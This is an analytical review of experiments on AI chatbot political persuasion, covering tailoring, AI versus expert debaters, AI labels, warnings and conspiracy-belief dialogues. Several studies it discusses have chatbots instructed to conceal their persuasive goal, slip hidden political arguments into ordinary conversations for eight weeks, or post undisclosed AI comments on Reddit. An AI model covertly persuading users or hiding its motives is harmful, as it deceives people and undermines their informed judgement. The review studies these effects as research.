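Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), compared tailoring with interaction. In May 2024 they recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment on immigration and 1,819 for one on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
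- a single message tailored to details such as the person's age, religion, income and party
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it introduced no arguments of its own and asked questions to draw out the person's doubts.

A control group read or chatted about board games. The first three methods in this list had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected each method to be more persuasive than the one before it. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the researchers calculated that they could have detected differences of about 1.5 points between methods.

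A 5% gain on a 3-point effect would be only 0.15 points, far too small for this experiment to detect, so its result on tailoring is compatible with the British one. In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues say that this contrasts sharply with the American result on conversation. But 41% to 52% of a 3-point effect is 1.2 to 1.6 points, which is about the limit of what Argyle and colleagues could detect. A nine-minute conversation can also contain much more information than a 200-word message, so the British advantage needn't come from the interaction itself.

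Argyle and colleagues used interaction to test the elaboration likelihood model, on the assumption that it makes people think harder about a message. They suggest that established theories of persuasion may need to be revised or even replaced, though they also urge caution. Replacing this model would go too far. It holds that careful thought makes the quality of the arguments matter more, but not that it always makes people easier to persuade. GPT-4 made much the same arguments in every condition. If those arguments were neither very strong nor very weak, thinking harder about them might have made little difference.

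The experiment also measured opinions only straight after the message, so it couldn't test the prediction that carefully considered opinions last longer. The researchers checked that GPT-4's text differed between conditions as intended, but this couldn't show how hard participants were thinking.

The results are harder to reconcile with theories that put audience fit first. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca held that a speaker has to start from what the audience already accepts. Two of the British prompts gave similar advice. One told the chatbot to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the listener's views before arguing. Both worked less well than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Chatbots may follow this advice badly. A demographic profile may also give little idea of what someone accepts. For example, a voter's age and party don't show whether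 she trusts hospital statistics or has a brother waiting for an operation.

### Adapting without a profile

A chatbot can learn about the person it is trying to persuade during the conversation. In one dialogue from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personalized persuasion, the client complains that protest "blocks traffic and bothers my friends". The persuader switches from abstract principles to the practical effects of protest, and the client reconsiders. This is a hand-picked success, so it shows that a model can adapt but not how much adapting helps.

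If adapting to a person's replies makes a chatbot more persuasive, the British figure of 0.43 points understates the value of tailoring, because it measures only what a stored profile adds to a chatbot that is already reading those replies. Argyle and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this adaptation matters, because GPT-4 received the profile in both kinds of persuasive conversation. The Polish comparison of general and individual arguments is a closer test, and it found little difference.

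A better test would give some participants the replies that a chatbot had written for somebody else with the same starting opinion. They would receive as much information as the original recipient, but it would not be tailored to them. Some replies might make no sense as answers to what they had said, so the researchers would have to pair participants carefully.

### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of typing

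Skilled people can adapt to a listener too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, compares AI with several groups of human persuaders, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion on ten British policy questions, relative to a neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points |
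|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with coaching | 9.7 |

The AI beat every group, by between 4.1 points (the coached debaters) and 8.2 points (the random laypeople). The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. They also had good reasons to try hard, since the best of them won up to £1,000 and each debater earned a bonus per conversation, averaging about £8.50, based on how they did relative to the AI.

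A coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI's speed explains more of the gap. Debaters had written 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second study, the researchers slowed one version of the AI to about the debaters' pace and message length. This version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

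The slower AI could still respond to what each person wrote, and its conversations had as many turns as before. It therefore seems unlikely that the AI beat the debaters because it understood people better, although shorter replies leave less room to adapt. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

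The contest's rules slowed the humans down further by not letting them paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of good replies might do better than a debater who had to write every sentence from scratch.

It isn't clear why a large number of claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may simply look like a strong case, as Petty and colleagues suspected in 1981. The paper also suggests that more claims make it likelier that the listener will meet an argument that suits them. Volume would then be a substitute for tailoring. If each claim has a chance q of being one that moves a particular person, and these chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of n claims does so is

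1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

With q = 0.05, the chance that at least one claim works is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. If a profile helps the persuader choose better claims and doubles q to 0.10, the chances rise to 72% and 98%. The profile adds 26 percentage points in the short conversation but only 13 in the long one, and 37 unselected claims are still more likely to succeed than 12 well-chosen ones. In this example, only one unselected claim in twenty works on any given person, so the audience is far from passive, yet an experiment with long conversations would find a fairly small benefit from tailoring.

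The example implies that tailoring should help most in short messages. The single tailored message in Argyle and colleagues' experiment did no better than the generic one, which counts against this explanation, at least for demographic profiles.

There is some evidence that listeners responded to the appearance of a strong case. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of their partner's claims were false. But someone who thinks carefully can also believe a plausible falsehood if she has no way to check it. Under the elaboration likelihood model, opinions based on mere appearance should fade faster. In a follow-up five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. This comparison is weak evidence because the remaining human effect was 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9.

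### Donations and signatures

In the last part of the contest, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The results might differ for larger sums and for conversations by voice or face to face, according to the paper.

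The AI succeeded with both opinions and money, but different techniques may work for each. In the petition experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in April 2026, effects on attitudes didn't predict effects on signing, and information seems to be part of the reason. Across versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, how much people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition and −0.15 with the effect on signing. In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.16.

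All eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing. Giving people facts about the issue raised it by 16.2 percentage points. Asking them to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from letting the chatbot combine any of the other seven strategies. This may mean that fitting the technique to the person helps a little, but a mixture of techniques might also work better regardless of the person.

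Other actions were harder to influence. In the first experiment, the chatbots increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by only £0.08. They also persuaded people to do slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for the organisation, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

These results limit what anyone can conclude from the study of 707 issues, which found a small gain from personal information but measured only opinions. The petition experiments didn't test whether using a person's profile makes them more likely to sign. But since the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, a campaign might gain more from using personal data to find those supporters than from using it to tailor what the chatbot says to each of them.

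### People who would rather not talk

All the British experiments recruited people through Prolific, and some also screened out people who seemed unlikely to engage. The study of 707 issues excluded anyone who failed a short writing test, and the contest excluded anyone who failed an engagement test marked by GPT-4.

In the study of 707 issues, participants had some choice over their exposure. They could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven. This shows that paid volunteers will often talk about politics for longer than they have to, but it is little evidence about people who would close the window when a political chatbot appears.

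Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their results to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the main findings hardly changed. They also note that effects in paid online samples correlate strongly with those in nationally representative surveys. They therefore expect the relative sizes of the gains from training, prompting and personalisation to hold elsewhere, even if the absolute effects don't. But a representative survey also consists of people who agreed to answer questions. In the contest, the AI's advantage was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, which makes it unlikely that some ordinary demographic group responds the opposite way. The researchers acknowledge that people who wouldn't opt into such conversations may respond differently.

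Even the ranking of persuasion techniques could change with a less willing audience. Among people who stayed to read the replies, chatbots instructed to supply facts were 27% more persuasive than those given a basic prompt. If that style made a quarter of the audience leave before reading anything, its total effect would be only 0.95 times that of the basic prompt (1.27 × 0.75).

Tailoring could instead become more valuable. One of its purposes is to attract attention, and an experiment that pays people for their attention can't measure most of that benefit. Suppose a personalised opening line raises the share of people who start a conversation from 2% to 3%, and the additional people are as easy to persuade as the rest. The campaign's total effect would rise by 50%, ten times the gain that personal information produced in the British study.

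## Trust in the chatbot as a source

People who stay in a conversation with a chatbot also form an opinion of it. They may know that it is an AI, know that it has instructions to change their mind, or think it competent and fair, and any of these beliefs can exist without the others. A customer can know that a shop's online assistant is software but not that it has instructions to sell her the more expensive phone. A juror knows that the defence lawyer wants an acquittal and may still think him honest and competent.

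Source trust is how competent and fair people believe a source to be. Knowing that the source is an AI, or that it aims to persuade, probably matters only if it changes that trust or makes people listen more critically.

### Telling people that an AI wrote the message

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI had written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and didn't tell the rest who the author was.

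Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of only 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0. If the AI label weakened the messages at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of their effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

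Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. The labels therefore gave many readers new information, but the messages were just as persuasive with a label as without one.

The word "expert" in the label complicates this result because it also presented the AI as competent. A plainer label might have reduced the message's persuasiveness more. The researchers also deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views. Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one, but age was one of five characteristics they tested, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

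Earlier experiments had often found a penalty for AI authorship. Noels and colleagues describe several in their survey, including one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But such judgements are a poor guide to whether a message changes anyone's mind. In another of these experiments, people rated an AI author as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do.

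Labels have more effect on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels reduced people's belief in what an AI-generated image implied. The reduction was 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because someone had to be there to take it, so labeling the picture as AI-generated removes the reason to believe it. The strength of an argument for importing cheaper medicines doesn't depend on who wrote it.

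### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before that date, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether that knowledge protects people, and compared it with telling them what the chatbot was trying to do.

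The researchers recruited 1,500 British adults, who each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. They chose these from the 707 issues in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, picking ones on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive. They also used that study's most effective instructions, which told the chatbot to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

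One group of participants saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the conversation and a banner during it. The third saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added: the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

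| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no detectable difference, probably because nobody needed it. In all three groups, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. (This can't explain the result for written messages, where the label did tell many readers something new.)

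Disclosing the instructions halved the effect. The reduction didn't depend significantly on whether people had supported the policy beforehand. People who had read the instructions said they argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, and they rated the chatbot about 5 points colder. They weren't significantly angrier, and they didn't leave early. They wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no notice.

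It is less clear which part of the disclosure caused the effect. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", apparently to everyone, so even people who saw no notice had some reason to suspect a motive. The notice also said that the chatbot had been told to hide its motive, and people who read it may have reacted more to the dishonesty than to the attempt to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested purpose, method and concealment together.

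People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may also be embarrassed to admit that it did. The experiment measured opinions straight after the conversation, so this embarrassment could account for some of the apparent protection.

### General and specific warnings

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a September preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the general warning told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". It didn't say whether anyone had done so in this case. The specific warning added that this AI had instructions to persuade the participant, and in which direction.

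In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers tested only the general warning. They measured its effect on an average of four opinion questions and a choice between two charities that might receive $100. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points (interval 0.7 to 2.9).

In the second experiment, 1,216 participants each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. The general warning reduced Grok's effect by 3.2 points and the specific warning reduced it by 3.5. Only the second reduction was statistically significant by the usual standard, though both were close to the threshold.

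Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The combined reduction was only 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. This fraction is lower than 48% probably because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The 48% is the better summary of the proportional reduction, but for many issues it means about half of a fairly small shift.

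Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between the general and the specific warning. However, their published test implies a margin of error of about 3 points either way on that difference, almost as large as the effect of either warning. The result is therefore too imprecise to show that naming the direction is useless. Naming it may well add little in a conversation of this kind, because a person can usually tell which side a chatbot is arguing for after its first reply.

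The general warning also mentions mistakes, so part of its effect could come from doubts about the chatbot's competence. Warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI overall, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### Whose side the chatbot is on

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed what people believed about the chatbot's fairness. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to correct one such belief in three rounds of conversation.

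Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data probably made it lean towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added accurate information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a real photograph of him. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump and read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund, while Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi and read about his donations to Democrats.

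Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any message. It fell by 0.86 points with the stronger message, 28% less than without one, and by 0.93 with the milder message. Both messages reduced persuasion significantly more than a notice that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts and are helpful tools rather than final authorities.

The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was similar to that notice but worked much better. The main difference seems to be that their warning raised the possibility of a motive, while the notice described an accidental fault that well-meaning engineers were trying to fix. The studies used different models, topics and participants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

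### Why a motive matters more than an author

Suppose a chatbot gives eight reasons for building denser housing and none against. A reader who takes it for a neutral adviser can treat the lack of objections as evidence that there are no good ones, because a neutral adviser would presumably have mentioned them. If she learns that it had instructions to argue for denser housing, she can't infer anything from the lack of objections. The eight reasons may still be true and new to her, so she has grounds to change her mind, but weaker ones. Knowing only that an AI wrote the list doesn't help her decide whether anything is missing from it.

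Disclosure reduces persuasion without ending it, which may be because the label "AI" doesn't point to a motive. This explanation fits the Bayesian account of trust, in which a listener discounts a source that would have made the same claim whether or not it was true. The Yale students who resisted articles from *Pravda* could guess a motive from the name.

Both teams that tested warnings about persuasion prefer a more psychological explanation, the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. It holds that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them defend themselves, for instance by looking for counterarguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported more counterarguing, but they answered the question about it after giving their final opinion, so they may have been explaining a decision they had already made.

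These explanations predict different results if the chatbot raised the objections unprompted. If people discount a message because they suspect something is missing, a balanced message should remain almost as persuasive when they know the chatbot's purpose. If knowing the purpose simply puts them on guard, balance may not help much. None of these experiments varied how balanced the chatbot was.

Whichever explanation is right, the value of p in a risk estimate depends on what the audience knows about the chatbot's purpose. In Lin and colleagues' American election experiment, participants apparently read beforehand that the AI was neutral. If disclosing a chatbot's purpose halves its effect, the result from such an experiment is about right for a campaign that hides its purpose, but twice the actual effect for one that discloses it.

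A disclosure rule would protect people only from operators who obey it, and its effect may fade as users get used to the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people who had read the instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A disclosure rule might therefore lead honest campaigns to avoid chatbots, and it would give dishonest ones more reason to conceal what they were doing.

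Warnings about a chatbot's bias can also make people less likely to give up false beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot argued for the view most economists hold. Among people who initially agreed strongly with a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning about bias gave up that belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

### The chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories

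In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The 20% reduction in belief is relative, so someone who was 80% confident in a theory would typically have ended at 64%. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, most participants still believed their theory afterwards. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told the magazine that the experiment was an important step forward but did not refute theories that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs. He thought those needs remained even where the belief had weakened.

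Nieman Lab reported that the chatbot worked even for people who strongly distrusted AI. Orchinik and Rand cite the same experiment as evidence that such people were less persuaded. Both can be true, because the chatbot could have persuaded these people but had a smaller effect on them than on others.

Later experiments, most by teams that included some of the same researchers, have also found reductions in conspiracy belief. *Just the facts* (2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories.

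In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people had a conversation with GPT-4o. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or about 12%, and confidence in other beliefs that most experts reject fell by 5 points. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an expert, and found no significant difference in how much confidence fell. At least 45% of those told they were talking with an expert apparently thought the expert was human, while 21% suspected an AI.

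An independent team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), reached the opposite conclusion about the source in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the arguments, but some participants thought they were debating with a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew their partner was an AI and by about 12.9 among those who thought it was a person. The team had predicted a larger drop in the group that knew it was an AI.

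Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and that difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that opinions of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. It could also be that a trainee social worker seems unusually impartial.

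The size of the gap depends partly on whom the researchers counted. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182 in that group, but had no reason to remove similar people from the group that knew about the AI. People who see through a deception may be more sceptical in general. If those 87 hadn't changed their minds, including them would have reduced the group's average fall from 12.9 points to about 8.8, and its lead over the AI-label group from 5.9 points to 1.7. Boissin and colleagues kept such doubters in their main analysis and got the same result when they excluded them.

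### Believers who argued back

The transcripts of the 2024 conversations are public and contain about 1.4 million words written by the chatbot. Pete Brown, Claire Wardle and David Scales analysed them with a statistical model and by close reading to learn how people had resisted. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reports that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory.

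Some of these participants thought the chatbot was naive. One complained that it took anything written down as the truth, and another that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows". Others objected to its reliance on official sources, or said that liberals had programmed it. The researchers call this negative anthropomorphism, which means attributing a human failing such as gullibility to a machine and dismissing what it says for that reason.

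These people all knew they were talking with an AI, but they had their own ideas of what an AI is. Someone who imagines a system that has read everything may trust it more than any human expert, while someone who imagines a mouthpiece for the government will trust it less. An AI label could therefore raise trust in some readers and lower it in others without changing the average. Gallegos and colleagues found no such differences by party or by experience with AI, but they didn't ask people what they thought an AI was.

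### Whether trials assume a passive audience

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure a person's belief, expose them to a message and measure the belief again. Wardle and colleagues argue that this design implicitly reproduces a stimulus–response model, in which a message produces an effect on its recipient. This is close to the passive-audience model that communication scholars have criticised for decades. It leaves out how people interpret the source and treats persuasion as something that happens to one person in one session.

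They also argue that a conversation isn't a fixed stimulus. Each reply depends on what the person has just written, and the researchers control only a short prompt. In the 2024 transcripts, for example, the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing that its prompt didn't mention, such as reflecting people's statements back to them. A result from such an experiment may apply only to one combination of model and prompt, so calling it an effect of "AI" would be too general.

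Wardle and colleagues also worry about harm to people who resist persuasion. Someone who ends a conversation by telling the chatbot to "take a hike" may leave with a firmer belief in the conspiracy, or with a lasting distrust of chatbots. They want researchers to find out before the conversation what participants think an AI is, read the transcripts, and interview participants later. They accept that randomised trials are essential and good at detecting effects, but don't think trials are enough.

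Randomisation works whether or not the audience is passive. Comparing two randomly assigned groups estimates the average treatment effect regardless of how each person interpreted the chatbot or how much it improvised. The improvisation is part of what the experiment tests, as it is when canvassers talk to voters. Wardle and colleagues' criticism therefore applies less to the design than to people who treat the resulting average as a fixed property of the chatbot.

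An average effect can hide people whose belief the conversation strengthened, much as an average across German towns would hide those where Nazi radio was associated with fewer antisemitic acts. An experiment can't identify these people, because each participant is in either the treatment group or the control group, never both.

An ordinary before-and-after trial can still provide some evidence that people respond differently. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the changes in confidence was 16.7 points among people who debated with a declared AI and 5.8 in the control group, whose members chatted about the fire department. If the debate had moved everyone by the same amount, the two figures should have been similar. Some of the extra variation may come from thinking about the theory at all, but the audience still seems unlikely to be purely passive.

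Quotations from people who resisted the chatbot can't show how common resistance is. The agenda article gives no count of participants who called the chatbot naive or biased, and the angriest messages are the most memorable. Any count would also have to be compared with one for the people the chatbot persuaded. If they called it naive just as often, this opinion wouldn't explain why others resisted. The opinion could also result from the disagreement, because people are tempted to call an opponent gullible when they can't answer the argument.

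DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment avoids much of this problem because they randomised what people read about the chatbot's bias and then examined 2,010 transcripts. Another AI model compared the transcripts in pairs and judged which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. Each transcript was compared about 60 times for each quality, and the researchers used the results to place the participants on a scale. People who had read the stronger message about bias wrote more and argued more, but weren't detectably more dismissive.

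This supports Wardle and colleagues' view that people's ideas about the source affect how they take part in the conversation. But these more argumentative participants still changed their minds about three-quarters as much as people who had read nothing, so arguing back is a poor sign that someone hasn't been persuaded. The scale also measures only how much participants argued relative to one another, so it can't show what share of them resisted.

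Evidence on whether the most committed believers are the hardest to move is mixed. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the original chatbot had a smaller effect on people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched and important to their identity. But *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and found that belief fell most among the strongest deniers. Their belief had the most room to fall, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle anyway. Confidence is also different from commitment. Someone may be sure that the election was stolen but seldom think about it, while a less certain person who has lost friends over the claim would find it much harder to back down.

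## Eight weeks of unannounced persuasion and the 2026 US midterm elections

Labels and warnings matter when a chatbot is arguing for something. But most chatbot conversations are about other things, such as recipes or spreadsheets, and whoever controls the chatbot could slip political arguments into them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works. Kalla also worked on the review of 49 campaign experiments and the Yale cost estimate.

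### Hidden arguments and one open conversation

Kalla registered his plan for the experiment in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic naturally arose, without disclosing that it was doing so. A comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

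Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

The open conversation makes the small effect of the hidden arguments much more informative. People who had the open conversation moved about as far as participants usually do in the Yale survey experiments, so Kalla hadn't picked a policy on which nobody changes their mind or recruited unusually stubborn people. Because Kalla assigned people to the groups at random, a difference in prior belief can't explain why the open conversation worked so much better than the hidden arguments.

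The effect of the hidden arguments may also be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that, perhaps to 0.05. The true effect could therefore be slightly negative or two or three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

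### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Users may have had little exposure to the policy because it seldom came up, or the arguments may have been weaker because the chatbot had to hide them. Users may also have had no motivation to engage with the arguments. Only this last explanation concerns receptivity, because even a perfectly passive audience would have moved very little in the other two cases.

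The abstract of Kalla's paper contains no figure for how often the policy came up, and a great deal depends on that number. The modified chatbot argued only when the topic arose, so it presumably had no effect on anyone who never mentioned it. The average effect is then

average effect = share of participants who met a hidden argument × effect on those who did.

With an average of 0.034, different shares imply very different effects on the people who met the arguments.

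| Share who met a hidden argument | Implied effect on them (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If every participant encountered the arguments, they had almost no effect, but if only one in ten did, they worked nearly as well as the open conversation. In that second case, the experiment would provide almost no evidence about whether people resist hidden persuasion.

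A low share is plausible for ordinary use. According to Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, researchers at Rutgers University analysed 3.9 million conversations by about 74,000 people in the United States over a year. That is about 53 conversations each, or eight in eight weeks. If one conversation in 100 touched on a particular economic policy, only about 8% of such people would meet the topic at all in that time. (The one in 100 is invented, and people who join a chatbot study may use the chatbot much more.)

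Hiding a motive doesn't in itself seem to weaken an argument. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a chatbot's instructions, they estimated that persuasion fell on all 60 issues, by at least 2 points out of 100. Their method pulls the estimates for single issues towards the average, so the issues may differ more than this suggests. But their chatbot concealed only its purpose and could still argue for one position throughout the conversation, whereas Kalla's had to fit its case into an answer about something else. The AI that beat champion debaters seems to have won largely by making many claims, and a chatbot can't put 37 claims about the minimum wage into a reply about a household budget without revealing that it is trying to persuade.

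A user who wants help with a budget also has little reason to think about the minimum wage. Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that she will hardly examine arguments about it, and that any change of opinion will soon fade. By contrast, someone who has agreed to discuss the policy expects to hear arguments and answer them.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 AI comments over about four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Users gave 137 of the comments, about one in 13, a "delta", the forum's mark for an argument that changed or significantly challenged the poster's view. The AI was hidden here too, but the topic always came up and the poster had asked for counterarguments. The result suggests that secrecy alone doesn't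 prevent persuasion, but a delta is a much looser measure than a survey answer, and some posters may award one out of courtesy, so the one in 13 isn't comparable with Kalla's percentages.

Two features of the measurements may also have widened the gap. Participants in an open conversation know which view the chatbot is promoting, so some may claim to agree out of politeness, which participants who haven't noticed a hidden argument can't do. The open conversation also came last, so if Kalla measured its effect straight afterwards, he compared a fresh change of opinion with what remained of the effect of arguments from the previous eight weeks.

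Other experiments suggest how quickly an initial effect fades. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand estimates that about half the effect remained after a month in the British experiments. If the same share remained here, 0.36 would fall to 0.18. With the smaller shares that remained in the American election experiment and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, it would fall to 0.12 or 0.05. The open conversation would still have the larger effect, but by a factor of between 1.5 and 5 instead of 11.

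Kalla could use records of the conversations to separate exposure from the other factors. Both chatbots behave identically until the policy first comes up, so he could compare only the people in each group who mentioned it. Comparing people who mentioned it with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who bring up economic policy probably care more about it. To separate the strength of the arguments from the motivation to engage, he would need two more groups. In one, the chatbot would argue openly when the topic came up. In the other, participants would be assigned to discuss the policy with a chatbot that argued as subtly as the hidden one.

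### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Multiplying the effect from a survey by the number of chatbot users does overstate the risk. For 10 million users, an effect of 21 percentage points would mean 2.1 million changed opinions, while the hidden arguments would have changed 100,000.

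But the survey experiments only estimate p for people who agree to talk, and Kalla's open conversation confirms that it is large. His figure for hidden persuasion already combines p with the chance of exposure. The fair comparison is therefore between hidden arguments to all of a chatbot's users and open conversations with the few who accept an invitation. If a share r of them accepts, open persuasion moves

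21 × r percentage points

of everyone invited, which is more than the 1 point from hidden persuasion only if r is above 4.8%. In the 2026 midterms, only about 1.2% of one firm's campaign texts led to a conversation. At that rate, open persuasion would move about a quarter of a point, or a quarter as much as hidden arguments.

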